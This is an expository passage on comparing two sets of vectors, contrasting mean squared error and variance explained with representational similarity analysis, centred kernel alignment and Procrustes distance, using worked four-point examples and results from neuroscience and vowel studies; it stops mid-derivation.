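# Comparing the neighbourhood structure of two sets of vectors: pairwise-similarity measures and mean squared error

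## Matching vectors point by point or by their relations to one another

Machine learning systems represent words, images and the intermediate steps of a computation as vectors, which are ordered lists of numbers. Researchers often have two sets of vectors for the same items and want to know how well the sets match. One method measures how far each vector lies from its partner in the other set, and its standard form is mean squared error (MSE). The other method compares the relations within each set, that is, which items lie close together and which lie far apart. Representational similarity analysis does this by correlating the two sets' tables of distances, and neighbour overlap does it by counting how many of an item's nearest neighbours are the same in both sets.

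Mean squared error (MSE) and pairwise-similarity measures can disagree about the same vectors. In *Do Neural Network Cross-Modal Mappings Really Bridge Modalities?*, Collell and Moens (2018) trained neural networks to predict text vectors from image vectors, and the reverse. They found that the neighbours of the predicted vectors resembled those of the inputs more than those of the targets, and concluded that MSE can mislead.

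### Vectors and the maps between them

An embedding is a vector that a trained model assigns to an item, usually so that similar items get similar vectors. Mikolov, Le and Sutskever (2013), in *Exploiting Similarities among Languages for Machine Translation*, used word embeddings from models that learn to predict a word from the words around it, or the surrounding words from the word. "School" and "university" appear in similar contexts, so training moves their vectors closer together. An activation vector is the state of a neural network at one layer, or stage of its computation, while it processes a particular input. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe activations as rich in information but, "as lists of raw numbers", opaque to people. Vectors can be long; Collell and Moens,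 for example, represented words with 300 numbers and images with 128 or 2,048.

A learned map f turns vectors of one kind into vectors of another. Training it requires pairs of an input vector and the target vector that f should output for the same item. Mikolov and colleagues paired the 5,000 most frequent words of one language with their translations from Google Translate, and fitted a matrix that brought each word's vector as close as possible to the vector of its translation. To translate a new word, they multiplied its vector by the matrix and looked up the word in the other language whose vector was most similar to the result. For English to Spanish, with embeddings trained on several billion words, the most similar word was the dictionary translation in 53% of cases, and the translation was among the five most similar words in 75%.

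The lookup is necessary because a predicted vector almost never coincides with the vector of an actual word. Image labelling works the same way: f maps the features of a picture into the space of word vectors, and the nearest word becomes the label, even if no picture with that label was in the training data. The user sees only the nearest word, so an error in the predicted vector matters only if it changes which word is nearest, and a small error in one direction can do that when a larger error in another does not. Mikolov and colleagues nonetheless fitted their matrix on squared error. Joulin, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018) objected in *Loss in Translation* that methods of this kind train on one criterion and translate with another.

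*Prediction is not Explanation* (2025) uses neighbours to test maps from embeddings to feature norms, which are tables of the properties that people attribute to concepts. It scores a map by how many of each concept's true neighbours remain neighbours among the predictions, and concludes that such maps recover similarities between concepts but not the individual properties.

### Squared error and variance explained

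Write X for the inputs, Y for the targets and f(X) for the predictions. Row i of each belongs to the same item, and there are N items. Then

$$\mathrm{MSE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert f(x_i)-y_i\rVert^2,$$

where the double bars stand for the length of a vector, the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates. Conventions vary. Collell and Moens put a factor of one half in front. Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, who map the activations of one language model to those of another, also divide by the number of coordinates. Such constants do not affect which of two maps has the lower error on the same data, but they make raw MSE figures from different papers hard to compare.

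MSE also depends on the scale of the vectors. If training can move the targets as well as the predictions, it can lower MSE by shrinking all the vectors. *Solving morphological analogies* (2023) describes this collapse, in which the error falls but retrieval does not improve because the relative distances stay the same.

The fraction of variance explained (FVE) removes both problems by dividing the error by the spread of the targets:

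$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1-\frac{\mathrm{MSE}}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)},\qquad \mathrm{Var}(Y)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert y_i-\bar y\rVert^2,$$

where $\bar y$ is the mean target. Halving every vector, target and predicted alike, divides both MSE and the variance by four and leaves FVE as it was. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no improvement on giving the mean as the answer every time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use FVE to judge a system that describes an activation in words and then rebuilds the activation from the description alone. Their trained systems reach 0.6 to 0.8.

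FVE has no lower limit. Simmons (2026), in *Figuring Out Figure 1*, gives an example using an equivalent score from a psychology experiment. Two nearly identical models, fitted to overlapping parts of the data, scored 0.019 on one held-out group of ratings and −8.077 on another. The second group had 11 ratings on a nine-point scale, most of them 9 and none below 7, so the group's mean predicted the ratings very well and the model scored badly by comparison. A very negative FVE can therefore come from a large error or from targets with very little spread.

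### Distances, angles and neighbours

The relational measures start from a number for every pair of items within one set. The most common choice is the Euclidean distance $\lVert u-v\rVert$, the ordinary straight-line distance. Another is cosine similarity,

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert},$$

where $u\cdot v$ is the inner product, the sum of the products of matching coordinates. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. It takes no account of length. The vectors (1, 0) and (10, 0) have a cosine of 1 although they lie 9 apart, while (1, 0) and (1, 1) have a cosine of only 0.71 and lie 1 apart. So the two measures can pick different neighbours.

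They cannot do so when every vector has length 1. Expanding the square gives

$$\lVert u-v\rVert^2=\lVert u\rVert^2+\lVert v\rVert^2-2\,u\cdot v=2-2\cos(u,v),$$

so the smallest distance always goes with the largest cosine. Joulin and colleagues rely on this identity to replace distances with inner products in word translation.

The k nearest neighbours of an item are the k other items with the smallest distance to it, or the highest cosine similarity. Collell and Moens define the neighbourhood structure of a set as all of its pairwise similarities under a chosen measure. A set of N items has N(N − 1)/2 of these, so 300 items have 44,850 pairwise similarities, while MSE averages 300 errors, one per item.

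### What each comparison ignores

A measure is invariant to a kind of change if making that change to either set, or different versions of it to both, leaves the score the same. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) sorts measures by their invariances. Three changes matter most here: shifting a whole set by a constant vector, rotating it, and multiplying it by a single positive number (uniform scaling). Each has a simple effect on the quantities defined above when applied to only one set.

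| Quantity | Shift | Rotation | Uniform scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSE and FVE | changes | changes | changes |
| Euclidean distances within the set | same | same | all multiplied by one factor |
| Nearest neighbours by distance | same | same | same |
| Cosines within the set | change | same | same |

A shift does not change the distances between vectors, because it cancels when one vector is subtracted from another. It does change the angles between them, because angles depend on where the origin is. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine of 0, and adding 10 to every coordinate raises the cosine to 0.995. Subtracting the mean from each set beforehand removes this dependence, as *Towards Measuring Representational Similarity of Large Language Models* (2023) notes.

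A shift or rotation leaves MSE unchanged only if it is applied to both the predictions and the targets. MSE needs a shared coordinate system, in which the fifth number of a prediction means the same thing as the fifth number of its target, and two separately trained systems don't have one. Khaous and Wisniewski (2026), in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, point out that a dimension of one network's internal state has no counterpart in a second network, and that the two may not have the same number of dimensions. MSE would then require subtracting, for example, a vector of 300 numbers from one of 2,048, which is impossible. Computing a table of distances within each set avoids this problem, because both tables have N rows and N columns whatever the lengths of the vectors. Comparing the tables uses only each item's relations to the others.

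The outputs of a learned map f lie in the same space as the targets Y, so either method can compare f(X) with Y. Only the relational method can in general compare f(X) with the inputs X, and Collell and Moens needed that comparison to show how much of the inputs' structure f preserved.

There are good reasons to disregard rotation when comparing neural networks. Neurons have no natural order, and swapping two of them is an orthogonal transformation, as are rotations and reflections. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) argue that a similarity measure should ignore orthogonal transformations and uniform scaling. They argue that it should still register a stretch along some directions and not others, because the relative sizes of the main directions are similar across networks trained from different random starting points and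 are useful across tasks. Mikolov and colleagues show an example of the structure that remains when orientation is ignored, in which the vectors for the words one to five form similar patterns in English and Spanish. They reduced the vectors to two dimensions and rotated the plots by hand to make the similarity clearer, so the plots illustrate the similarity more than they measure it.

Invariance is a fault when the coordinates have a fixed meaning. Klabunde and colleagues give the example of word embeddings with an axis that runs from "dark" to "bright", which a rotation would scramble. They also note that a measure that ignores the order of coordinates would treat two classifiers as equivalent even if each gave 100% probability to a different class. Invariance is also a problem when a program built for the target vectors has to take the predictions as input. Sudakov and colleagues feed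 their mapped activations to a probe (a small classifier) trained on the target model, whose output depends on the individual coordinates.

### Four predictions for the same four targets

The smallest useful example has four items, A, B, C and D, whose targets lie on a line at 0, 1, 2.2 and 3.2. Their mean is 1.6 and their variance is (2.56 + 0.36 + 0.36 + 2.56)/4 = 1.46. On a line, cosine can only distinguish left from right, so distance is the measure to use. Here are four possible predictions:

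| Prediction | A, B, C, D | MSE | FVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) every point shifted by 3 | 3, 4, 5.2, 6.2 | 9 | −5.2 |
| (b) distances from the mean halved | 0.8, 1.3, 1.9, 2.4 | 0.365 | 0.75 |
| (c) B and C each moved by 0.2 | 0, 1.2, 2.0, 3.2 | 0.02 | 0.986 |
| (d) every point at the mean | 1.6, 1.6, 1.6, 1.6 | 1.46 | 0 |

Judged by error, (c) is nearly perfect, (b) is fair, (d) is useless and (a) is about six times worse than useless. The distances within each set tell a different story:

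| Pair | Targets | (a) | (b) | (c) | (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0 |
| A–C | 2.2 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 0 |
| A–D | 3.2 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 0 |
| B–C | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 |
| B–D | 2.2 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 0 |
| C–D | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0 |

Prediction (a) reproduces every distance exactly. Prediction (b) halves every distance, which preserves their ratios and each item's nearest neighbour. In (c), the two middle points, B and C, have moved towards each other. Among the targets, B is 1.0 from A and 1.2 from C, so its nearest neighbour is A. Among the predictions, B is 1.2 from A and 0.8 from C, and B and C have become each other's nearest neighbours. Half of the four items have therefore changed their nearest neighbour, at an FVE of 0.986. The change is local, though, since A and D are still the farthest pair and no distance is off by more than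 0.4. In (d), all the distances are zero, so no item has a nearest neighbour, yet the MSE is less than a sixth of that of (a).

Prediction (a) is still poor for retrieval, which looks for the nearest *target* to each prediction and so again requires shared coordinates. All four points of (a) lie nearest to the target of D, so three of the four lookups fail. Prediction (b) gets two right, B and C. Prediction (c) gets all four right, despite its altered neighbours. Collell and Moens write that the success of retrieval and labelling relies entirely on giving the predictions the neighbourhood structure of the targets. This claim is too strong, because retrieval can fail with matching structure if the whole set is in the wrong place, and can succeed without it if each prediction is close enough to its own target.

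Something like (c) seems to happen in real maps. Sudakov and colleagues trained maps between seven language models by minimising MSE and tested them on 300 prompts. For models of comparable size, the true target was the nearest neighbour of the mapped vector 83% of the time. But when they compared the five nearest neighbours on the two sides, only about 42% of the distinct items across both lists were shared, or roughly three neighbours out of five. MSE and the retrieval scores still ranked the maps in broadly the same order.

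Shahzad (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Learn Structure-Preserving Maps?*, trained networks to match target vectors both point by point and by their relations to one another. The networks mapped 8-number summaries of handwritten digits to 16-number targets of length 1, and the training loss added a penalty for errors in the pairwise inner products to the usual MSE. As the weight on the penalty rose from 0 to 100, the average inner-product error fell from 0.070 to 0.029, but MSE rose from 0.005 to 0.037. This was a small study of one artificial task, and the trade-off was a property of those networks and their training. Kernel ridge regression, an older method that predicts from an item's similarity to the training examples, did better on both measures, with an inner-product error of 0.0144 and an MSE of 0.0013.

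## Representational similarity analysis

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) correlates the distance tables of two sets of vectors. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) proposed it in *Representational similarity analysis* as a way for neuroscientists to test computational models against recordings of brain activity. A model consists of artificial units, while a brain scanner measures voxels, small blocks of tissue that each hold many thousands of neurons, and nobody knows which unit should correspond to which voxel. The same problem arises when comparing two people, two species or two recording methods. Kriegeskorte, Kiani and Bandettini compared monkeys with humans, using electrodes in the monkeys and functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) in the humans. Because electrodes and voxels don't correspond one to one, the researchers computed distances within each species and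 compared those between species. Kriegeskorte and Kievit, in *Representational geometry*, call this the "representational dissimilarity trick". They point out that without it, researchers would have to work out a mapping between the two systems, which generally takes a separate set of experimental data.

### From two sets of vectors to one score

The analyst chooses N items and obtains a vector for each from both systems. The table of distances within one set is its dissimilarity matrix (RDM). The diagonal holds only zeros and the lower half repeats the upper half, which leaves the N(N − 1)/2 entries above the diagonal. The monkey and human study used 92 images, which, as Ritchie (2021) notes, means 4,186 distances for a single matrix. The analyst lists the entries of both matrices in the same order of pairs and correlates the lists:

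$$\mathrm{RSA}(X,Y)=\mathrm{corr}\big(\,[d(x_i,x_j)]_{i<j}\,,\;[d'(y_i,y_j)]_{i<j}\big).$$

The distance measures d and d′ can differ. Many analysts use Spearman's correlation, which replaces each number with its rank before computing an ordinary (Pearson) correlation. *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream* uses this method with 24 objects, comparing lists of 276 pairwise distances from fMRI, electrical recordings from the scalp and the layers of an artificial network.

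The four-point example has six pairs. In prediction (c), the two middle points, B and C, moved towards each other and became nearest neighbours. Its Spearman score follows from the ranks of the distances, with tied distances sharing the average of their ranks:

| Pair | Target distance | Rank | Distance in (c) | Rank | Product of deviations from the mean rank, 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 2.5 | 2.00 |
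| A–C | 2.2 | 4.5 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 1.00 |
| A–D | 3.2 | 6 | 3.2 | 6 | 6.25 |
| B–C | 1.2 | 3 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.25 |
| B–D | 2.2 | 4.5 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 1.00 |
| C–D | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 2.5 | 2.00 |

The products add up to 13.5. The squared deviations add up to 16.5 in each list, so the score is 13.5/16.5 = 0.82. Predictions (a) and (b) both score 1, since shifting the points doesn't change any distance and halving the distances doesn't change their order. Prediction (d) has no score because all its distances are zero, which makes all its ranks equal and the formula's denominator zero.

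A map that almost reaches (d) can still have a perfect RSA score. If f shrinks the targets towards their mean until only 1% of the spread remains, the distances keep their order and RSA is still 1, although the fraction of variance explained (FVE) is only 0.02.

The result also depends on the choice of correlation. For (c), Pearson's correlation of the distances is 0.96 and Spearman's is 0.82. Squaring the distances first, as many formulas do, raises Pearson's to 0.98 but cannot change Spearman's, because squaring preserves their order. The cosine similarity of the two lists, which is Pearson's correlation without subtracting the means, is 0.99. Pearson's correlation suits a model that predicts the distances up to a scale factor and an added constant, and Spearman's suits one that predicts only their order. *Comparing representational geometries using whitened unbiased-distance-matrix similarity*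 (Diedrichsen, Berlot and colleagues, 2020) recommends Kendall's tau-a, another rank correlation, when a model predicts the same distance for many pairs.

### Why the large distances dominate

In the table above, A–D contributes 6.25 of the 13.5, nearly half of the score. With Pearson's correlation, it contributes 56% of the total. B and C moved closer together, which changed two of the four nearest neighbours, but B–C still contributes positively because its distance was below average both before and after, falling from the third smallest to the smallest.

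In a large set, most of the pairs that contribute to the score are not nearest neighbours. If each of the N items in a set has k nearest neighbours, at most Nk of the set's N(N − 1)/2 pairs are neighbours. For 300 items with five neighbours each, that is at most 1,500 of 44,850 pairs, or 3.3%.

How little the neighbours can matter is easy to work out for an extreme case. Suppose that 100 items form ten tight groups of ten, with the groups at clearly different distances from one another, and that a map puts every item in the right group but shuffles the items at random within it. An item then has its correct nearest neighbour only one time in nine. Of the 4,950 pairs, 450 lie within a group. For m pairs without ties, Spearman's correlation is

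$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum \Delta^2}{m(m^2-1)},$$

where Δ is the change in a pair's rank. Shuffling the 450 smallest distances among themselves lowers it by about (450/4,950)³ = 0.0008 on average. Each pair of groups also contributes a block of 100 nearly equal distances, and shuffling within all 45 blocks costs another 0.0004. RSA is therefore about 0.999 for a map that has lost all the structure inside the groups. A high score is good evidence that the coarse arrangement is right, and weak evidence about neighbours.

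Whether that is a fault depends on the question. Coarse arrangement matters to someone who wants to know whether a brain region separates animals from tools. But Lin and Kriegeskorte (2024), in *The topology and geometry of neural representations*, argue that variation among large distances may reveal little about what a system computes. Once two items are perfectly distinguishable, moving them further apart does not make them easier to distinguish. An item must also lie in a small region to be near related items, but it can be far from unrelated ones in many directions, so the exact distances between unrelated items may be accidents of one brain or one training run. Measurement noise can also swamp very small distances.

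Lin and Kriegeskorte therefore transform the distances before comparing them. A distance d becomes 0 if it is at or below a lower threshold l, 1 if it is at or above an upper threshold u, and (d − l)/(u − l) if it is in between. With l = 1.0 and u = 1.1, only A–B and C–D count as close among the four targets, and only B–C does in prediction (c). The Pearson correlation then drops from 0.96 to −0.32. In their tests on fMRI data and simulations, the transformed distances identified matching brain regions and network layers about as well as standard RSA did, so the discarded detail was unnecessary for that task.

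### The choice of distance

Unlike Euclidean distance, cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) ignores the lengths of the vectors. The vectors (0.01, 0) and (0, 0.01) are very close in Euclidean distance, but their cosine distance is 1, the same as for (1, 0) and (0, 1). When short vectors are mostly noise, that noise produces large dissimilarities under cosine distance.

Correlation distance, 1 − r, is cosine distance computed after subtracting from each vector the average of its own coordinates. Kriegeskorte and Kievit describe it as a popular choice because this subtraction removes a brain region's overall level of activity. It has the same weakness as cosine distance with short vectors. Once each vector has had its average subtracted and its length set to 1, correlation distance and Euclidean distance rank all pairs in the same order.

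Mahalanobis distance measures differences relative to noise. With Σ for the covariance of the noise, which describes how much each coordinate fluctuates and which coordinates fluctuate together, the squared distance is

$$d^2(u,v)=(u-v)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(u-v).$$

If the noise in one coordinate has twice the standard deviation of the noise in another, and the two are independent, a squared difference in the noisier coordinate counts a quarter as much. The resulting distance tracks how reliably an observer could tell two items apart from a noisy measurement. Estimating the noise covariance Σ requires repeated measurements. An ordinary network gives the same vector each time it processes the same input, so there is no such noise to estimate.

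### Noise and cross-validated distances

Noise makes distances too large. Two items with identical true vectors will still differ when someone measures them. Diedrichsen and colleagues work this out for the squared Euclidean distance, divided by the number of coordinates P. If an experimenter measures the difference δ between two items M times and averages the results, the expected value of the estimate is

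$$\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert^2}{P}+\frac{v}{M},$$

where v is the variance of the noise in one measurement of the difference. When v is the same for every pair, the excess is a constant, and correlation ignores it. When v varies, the excess distorts the geometry. In one simulation Diedrichsen and colleagues generated pure noise for four conditions, with a slight correlation (0.15) between the noise in neighbouring ones, as can happen when a scanner records conditions in a fixed order. Neither of two candidate models was right, but RSA chose the same one 76.8% of the time.

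Cross-validated distances avoid the bias. They multiply the difference from one measurement by the difference from another, and never by itself:

$$\tilde d=\frac{1}{M(M-1)}\sum_{m\neq n}\frac{\hat\delta_m\cdot\hat\delta_n}{P}.$$

Noise from independent measurements cancels on average, so the expected value is the true squared distance, though individual estimates can be negative. In the pure-noise simulation, cross-validation returned the choice between the models to chance, 50%. Cross-validation also increases the random error. The part of the variance that comes from noise alone grows by a factor of M/(M − 1), which is 2 for two measurements and close to 1 for many.

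Since zero now means "no difference", the analyst can compare the lists by cosine similarity, which keeps the information in the zero point that correlation discards. Diedrichsen and colleagues simulated two models with the same categories but different ratios of within-category to between-category distance, and could not distinguish them by correlation.

### Pairs that share an item

The 44,850 distances among 300 items are not independent, since one badly measured item affects all 299 distances that involve it. Diedrichsen and colleagues give a correlation of 0.25 between two squared distances that share an item in the simplest case, where all true distances are zero and the noise is independent and equal across items. The difference between items 1 and 2 and the difference between items 1 and 3 both contain the noise of item 1. That noise makes up half the variance of each difference,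 so the differences have a correlation of 0.5. Squaring normally distributed quantities squares their correlation, which gives 0.25.

These dependences make some features of the matrix much less certain than others. With 40 items, the average of all distances varies 40 times as much as most other patterns in the matrix, yet an ordinary correlation or cosine gives every direction equal weight. Whitening corrects this. With V for the covariance of the distance estimates, the whitened cosine similarity of two lists d and m is

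$$\frac{d^{\top}V^{-1}m}{\sqrt{(d^{\top}V^{-1}d)(m^{\top}V^{-1}m)}}.$$

Diedrichsen and colleagues found in earlier simulations that ignoring the covariance led to 3–12% fewer correct choices between models. When they simulated data from three published fMRI designs, whitening brought RSA close to the best possible accuracy in many cases. Whitened cosine scores are often near 1 for most models, so they suggest comparing each score with that of a model that makes all items equally distant. The whitened cosine equals linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares inner products, when the distances are not cross-validated and the noise is independent and equal.

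Significance tests must account for the same dependence. To test whether two matrices are related at all, Kriegeskorte and Kievit describe shuffling the item labels of one matrix many times and recomputing the correlation each time. Shuffling labels moves whole rows and columns together, which preserves the dependence that shuffling individual distances would destroy.

Comparing two models requires an estimate of how much their scores would change with other items. Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, obtain one with a bootstrap, which draws items from the original set with replacement and recalculates the scores each time. A drawn set usually contains some items twice, and the method leaves out the distance between an item and its own copy. If the results should also hold for new people, the bootstrap has to draw people as well.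 Doing both at once counts the measurement noise three times. Drawing only people or only items counts it once in each case, so Schütt and colleagues combine the three variances as

$$2(\hat\sigma^2_{\text{people}}+\hat\sigma^2_{\text{items}})-\hat\sigma^2_{\text{both}},$$

which leaves the noise in the total once.

They also simulated the effect of ignoring variation between items. Two models were equally good over 1,000 items, but each simulated experiment used only a small sample of them. Tests that allowed for variation between people but not between items found a difference in up to 60% of experiments with 40 people, where the intended rate was 5%. Adding people made the problem worse, because it gave a more precise estimate of a difference that existed only for the sampled items. The bootstraps that resampled items kept the rate below 5%.

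Noise also limits how high a score can go, even for a correct model. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) introduced software that estimates this limit, called the noise ceiling. Kriegeskorte (2015) explained in a workshop talk that the average of all the subjects' matrices has the smallest total squared distance to the individual matrices, so no model can score higher than this average does. Comparing each subject's matrix with the average of the *other* subjects' matrices gives a more cautious estimate. A correlation of 0.3 may be nearly perfect if the ceiling is 0.35 but poor if it is 0.9. When both sets of vectors come from networks that always return the same output for the same input, the ceiling is 1.

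### The choice of items: vowels in fifteen languages

All of these refinements apply after someone has chosen the items. Khaous and Wisniewski measured how much that choice matters. They used speech because it provides a reference that does not depend on the models being tested. Vowels differ mainly in their first two formants, the lowest resonances of the vocal tract, which vary with the tongue's height and how far back it lies. Standard signal processing can measure both formants from a recording, so each vowel category has a position in a plane, and the distances between these positions form a reference matrix.

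The recordings covered fifteen languages, with between five vowel categories (Spanish) and 28 (English). For each of 27 representations, Khaous and Wisniewski averaged the vectors of all instances of a vowel, computed cosine distances between the categories, and correlated them with the reference distances by Spearman's method. These are the median scores over the languages:

| Representation | RSA with the vowel plane |
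|---|---|
| The reference compared with itself | 0.99997 |
| Eight models trained on speech or other audio | 0.9003 |
| Three standard summaries of the sound spectrum, with no training | 0.8535 |
| Four neural audio compressors | 0.8421 |
| The first four formants as a vector | 0.7571 |
| Nine networks with random weights | 0.5024 |
| One image model, fed pictures of the sound at two frame rates | 0.3298 |

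The controls are needed to interpret the scores, because a speech network reaches a correlation of 0.50 before any training, which would otherwise suggest moderate agreement. Noise in the reference was minor. Khaous and Wisniewski split the recordings in half, compared the two reference matrices, and found reliability between 0.968 and 1.000 after correcting for the halved data. They caution that this shows only that the reference is stable, since an error that the formant software makes consistently would appear in both halves.

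They then varied the categories in English and measured the gap between HuBERT, a model trained on unlabelled speech, and a standard spectral summary. They drew 500 random subsets of the categories at each of several sizes. With five categories, the gap averaged 0.0545 in HuBERT's favour, but two random choices of five gave gaps that differed by 0.146 on average. Changing the number of categories, from five up to all 28, changed the average gap by only 0.005.

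| Categories in the subset | Average gap | Standard deviation across subsets |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.055 | 0.144 |
| 7 | 0.054 | 0.082 |
| 12 | 0.059 | 0.047 |
| 15 | 0.058 | 0.037 |
| 20 | 0.058 | 0.023 |

The number of categories has little effect on the average gap over hundreds of subsets, but it matters a great deal to a researcher who has only one subset. The spread across subsets falls from 0.144 with five categories to 0.023 with 20. If the gaps at five categories were roughly normally distributed, about a third of the subsets would put the spectral summary ahead. Part of the fall in spread comes from the design, since any two subsets of 20 from 28 categories share at least 12, while two subsets of five typically share about one. Five categories also give only ten distances, so the possible scores are about 0.012 apart.

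The result holds even when implausible subsets are excluded. Restricting the subsets of five to those about as spread out as real vowel inventories reduced the standard deviation by about a fifth, to 0.113, which is still twice the gap. Four simple statistics of how a subset's categories covered the vowel plane predicted its effect poorly, accounting for a tenth of the variance.

Several other choices affected the comparison. Coarser categories favoured weak representations: merging the 28 English categories into 12 raised the six weakest by 0.12 on average and the six strongest by 0.03. In Polish, the one language where the spectral summary was ahead, discarding vowels shorter than 100 milliseconds cut its lead from 0.047 to 0.002. Reporting each network at its best layer gave networks with many layers more chances to score well, and Khaous and Wisniewski attribute 46% of the reported margin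 over the spectral summaries to this. Numerical precision also mattered where vectors were nearly parallel, as in untrained networks, because the smallest cosine distances were about one millionth and rounding determined their order. Recomputing with more digits raised one score from 0.794 to 0.891, though at a layer the study does not report.

Rankings of models were more stable than the gaps. Across all 27 representations, rankings from two random selections of 14 categories had an average correlation of 0.93. With five categories, a realistic number since Spanish has only five vowel categories, the average correlation was 0.54 across all representations and 0.31 among the 16 trained and spectral ones. Rankings of languages by how well the models represent them were sensitive to the distance measure, with a correlation of only 0.43 between the rankings before and after it was changed.

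The sizes of these effects are specific to vowels. Only English had enough categories for the experiment with subsets, and each row was an average over many recordings of one category. In most comparisons of predictions with targets, a row is a single image, word or activation, so there are no categories to merge, and a test set often has hundreds of rows instead of five. The steep fall in the spread suggests that random sampling would matter much less there. Khaous and Wisniewski repeated their test of layers on images. When every network was compared at the same relative depth, five of the twelve comparisons between trained vision models and untrained baselines were contested, against one when each network used its best layer.

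The argument about the choice of items also applies outside speech, because RSA uses only the distances among the items included. Testing an image-to-text map on animals alone measures whether it arranges animals correctly. Including vehicles and furniture adds many between-category distances, so a map that separates the three categories can score well even if it arranges the animals incorrectly.

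## Centred kernel alignment and Procrustes distance

Mean squared error (MSE) compares the positions of paired vectors, while RSA compares the distances within each set, often only by rank. Procrustes distance and centred kernel alignment (CKA) lie between the two. Procrustes distance is a squared error, like MSE, but the analyst first rotates one set to fit the other. CKA compares pairwise relations within each set, as RSA does, but it uses inner products and takes their magnitudes into account.

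Let X and Y be two sets of vectors, with one item per row and each set's mean subtracted. When comparing predictions with targets, f(X) takes the place of X.

### Inner products in place of distances

Kornblith and colleagues proposed linear CKA for comparing the layers of neural networks. It is the cosine similarity between the two tables of inner products:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\sum_{i,j}(x_i\cdot x_j)(y_i\cdot y_j)}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}(x_i\cdot x_j)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}(y_i\cdot y_j)^2}}=\frac{\lVert X^{\top}Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}.$$

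Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. An inner product is positive when two items lie in similar directions from the mean and negative when they lie on opposite sides of it.

These tables carry the same information as tables of squared distances. Expanding the square gives the distances from the inner products, and because the mean is zero, the conversion also works in reverse:

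$$d_{ij}^2=x_i\cdot x_i+x_j\cdot x_j-2\,x_i\cdot x_j,\qquad x_i\cdot x_j=-\tfrac12\left(d_{ij}^2-a_i-a_j+b\right),$$

where $a_i$ is the average of row i of the table of squared distances and b is the average of the whole table. Williams (2025), in *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment*, shows that RSA becomes identical to linear CKA if the analyst uses squared Euclidean distances, centres both tables in this way and compares them by cosine similarity.

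Ordinary RSA omits the centring, which can change the result completely. If three items have coordinates 1, −1 and 0 in one set and 1, 1 and −2 in the other, the coordinates are uncorrelated, so CKA is 0. The squared distances are 4, 1 and 1 in the first set and 0, 9 and 9 in the second. The cosine similarity of these distances is 1/3, which Williams gives as the lowest value possible for three points in a plane. Their Pearson correlation is −1, because the pair that is farthest apart in the first set coincides in the second.

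RSA and CKA agree when the match is perfect. If CKA is 1, the two tables of inner products are proportional, so the distances are too, and RSA is also 1. Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, argue that the choice of measure also matters little when two networks solve a hard enough task using no more units than they need. Their main theorems concern stricter and looser kinds of match, not RSA and CKA scores. If the activations of two such networks match up to a linear map and a shift at two adjacent layers, the individual units of the earlier layer also match one to one, up to rescaling. In their study of vowels, Khaous and Wisniewski found that RSA, CKA and Procrustes all favoured trained speech models over spectral summaries, by margins of the same order after rescaling. They rescaled the margins because the range between untrained networks and a perfect score was 0.50 for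 RSA, 0.33 for CKA and 0.17 for Procrustes.

CKA can also replace the inner product with another kernel function. The Gaussian kernel, $\exp(-\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2/\ell)$, falls towards zero as two items move apart, so differences among large distances have little effect. Williams points out that this makes the kernel closely related to the thresholded distances of Lin and Kriegeskorte. Kornblith and colleagues found that linear and Gaussian kernels gave similar results in most of their experiments, and most later work has used the linear version.

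### Squared error with rotation forgiven

Procrustes distance is the smallest squared error that any rotation or reflection Q can achieve:

$$P^2(X,Y)=\min_{Q^{\top}Q=I}\lVert X-YQ\rVert_F^2.$$

Many papers use its square root, P. A rotation leaves the lengths of the vectors in Y unchanged, so expanding the square gives

$$\lVert X-YQ\rVert_F^2=\lVert X\rVert_F^2+\lVert Y\rVert_F^2-2\,\mathrm{tr}(X^{\top}YQ),$$

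where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Only the last term depends on Q. Any matrix has a singular value decomposition, so write $X^{\top}Y=USV^{\top}$, where U and V are orthogonal and S has the non-negative singular values $s_1,s_2,\dots$ on its diagonal. Then $\mathrm{tr}(X^{\top}YQ)=\sum_i s_i z_{ii}$, where $Z=V^{\top}QU$. Z is also orthogonal, so none of its entries can exceed 1, and the sum is largest when Z is the identity matrix, which means $Q=VU^{\top}$. The maximum is the sum of the singular values, known as the nuclear norm and written $\lVert\cdot\rVert_*$. Therefore

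$$P^2(X,Y)=\lVert X\rVert_F^2+\lVert Y\rVert_F^2-2\lVert X^{\top}Y\rVert_*.$$

MSE has the plain trace $\mathrm{tr}(X^{\top}Y)$ in place of the nuclear norm, and it also counts any difference between the original means, $\bar x$ and $\bar y$. The exact relation is

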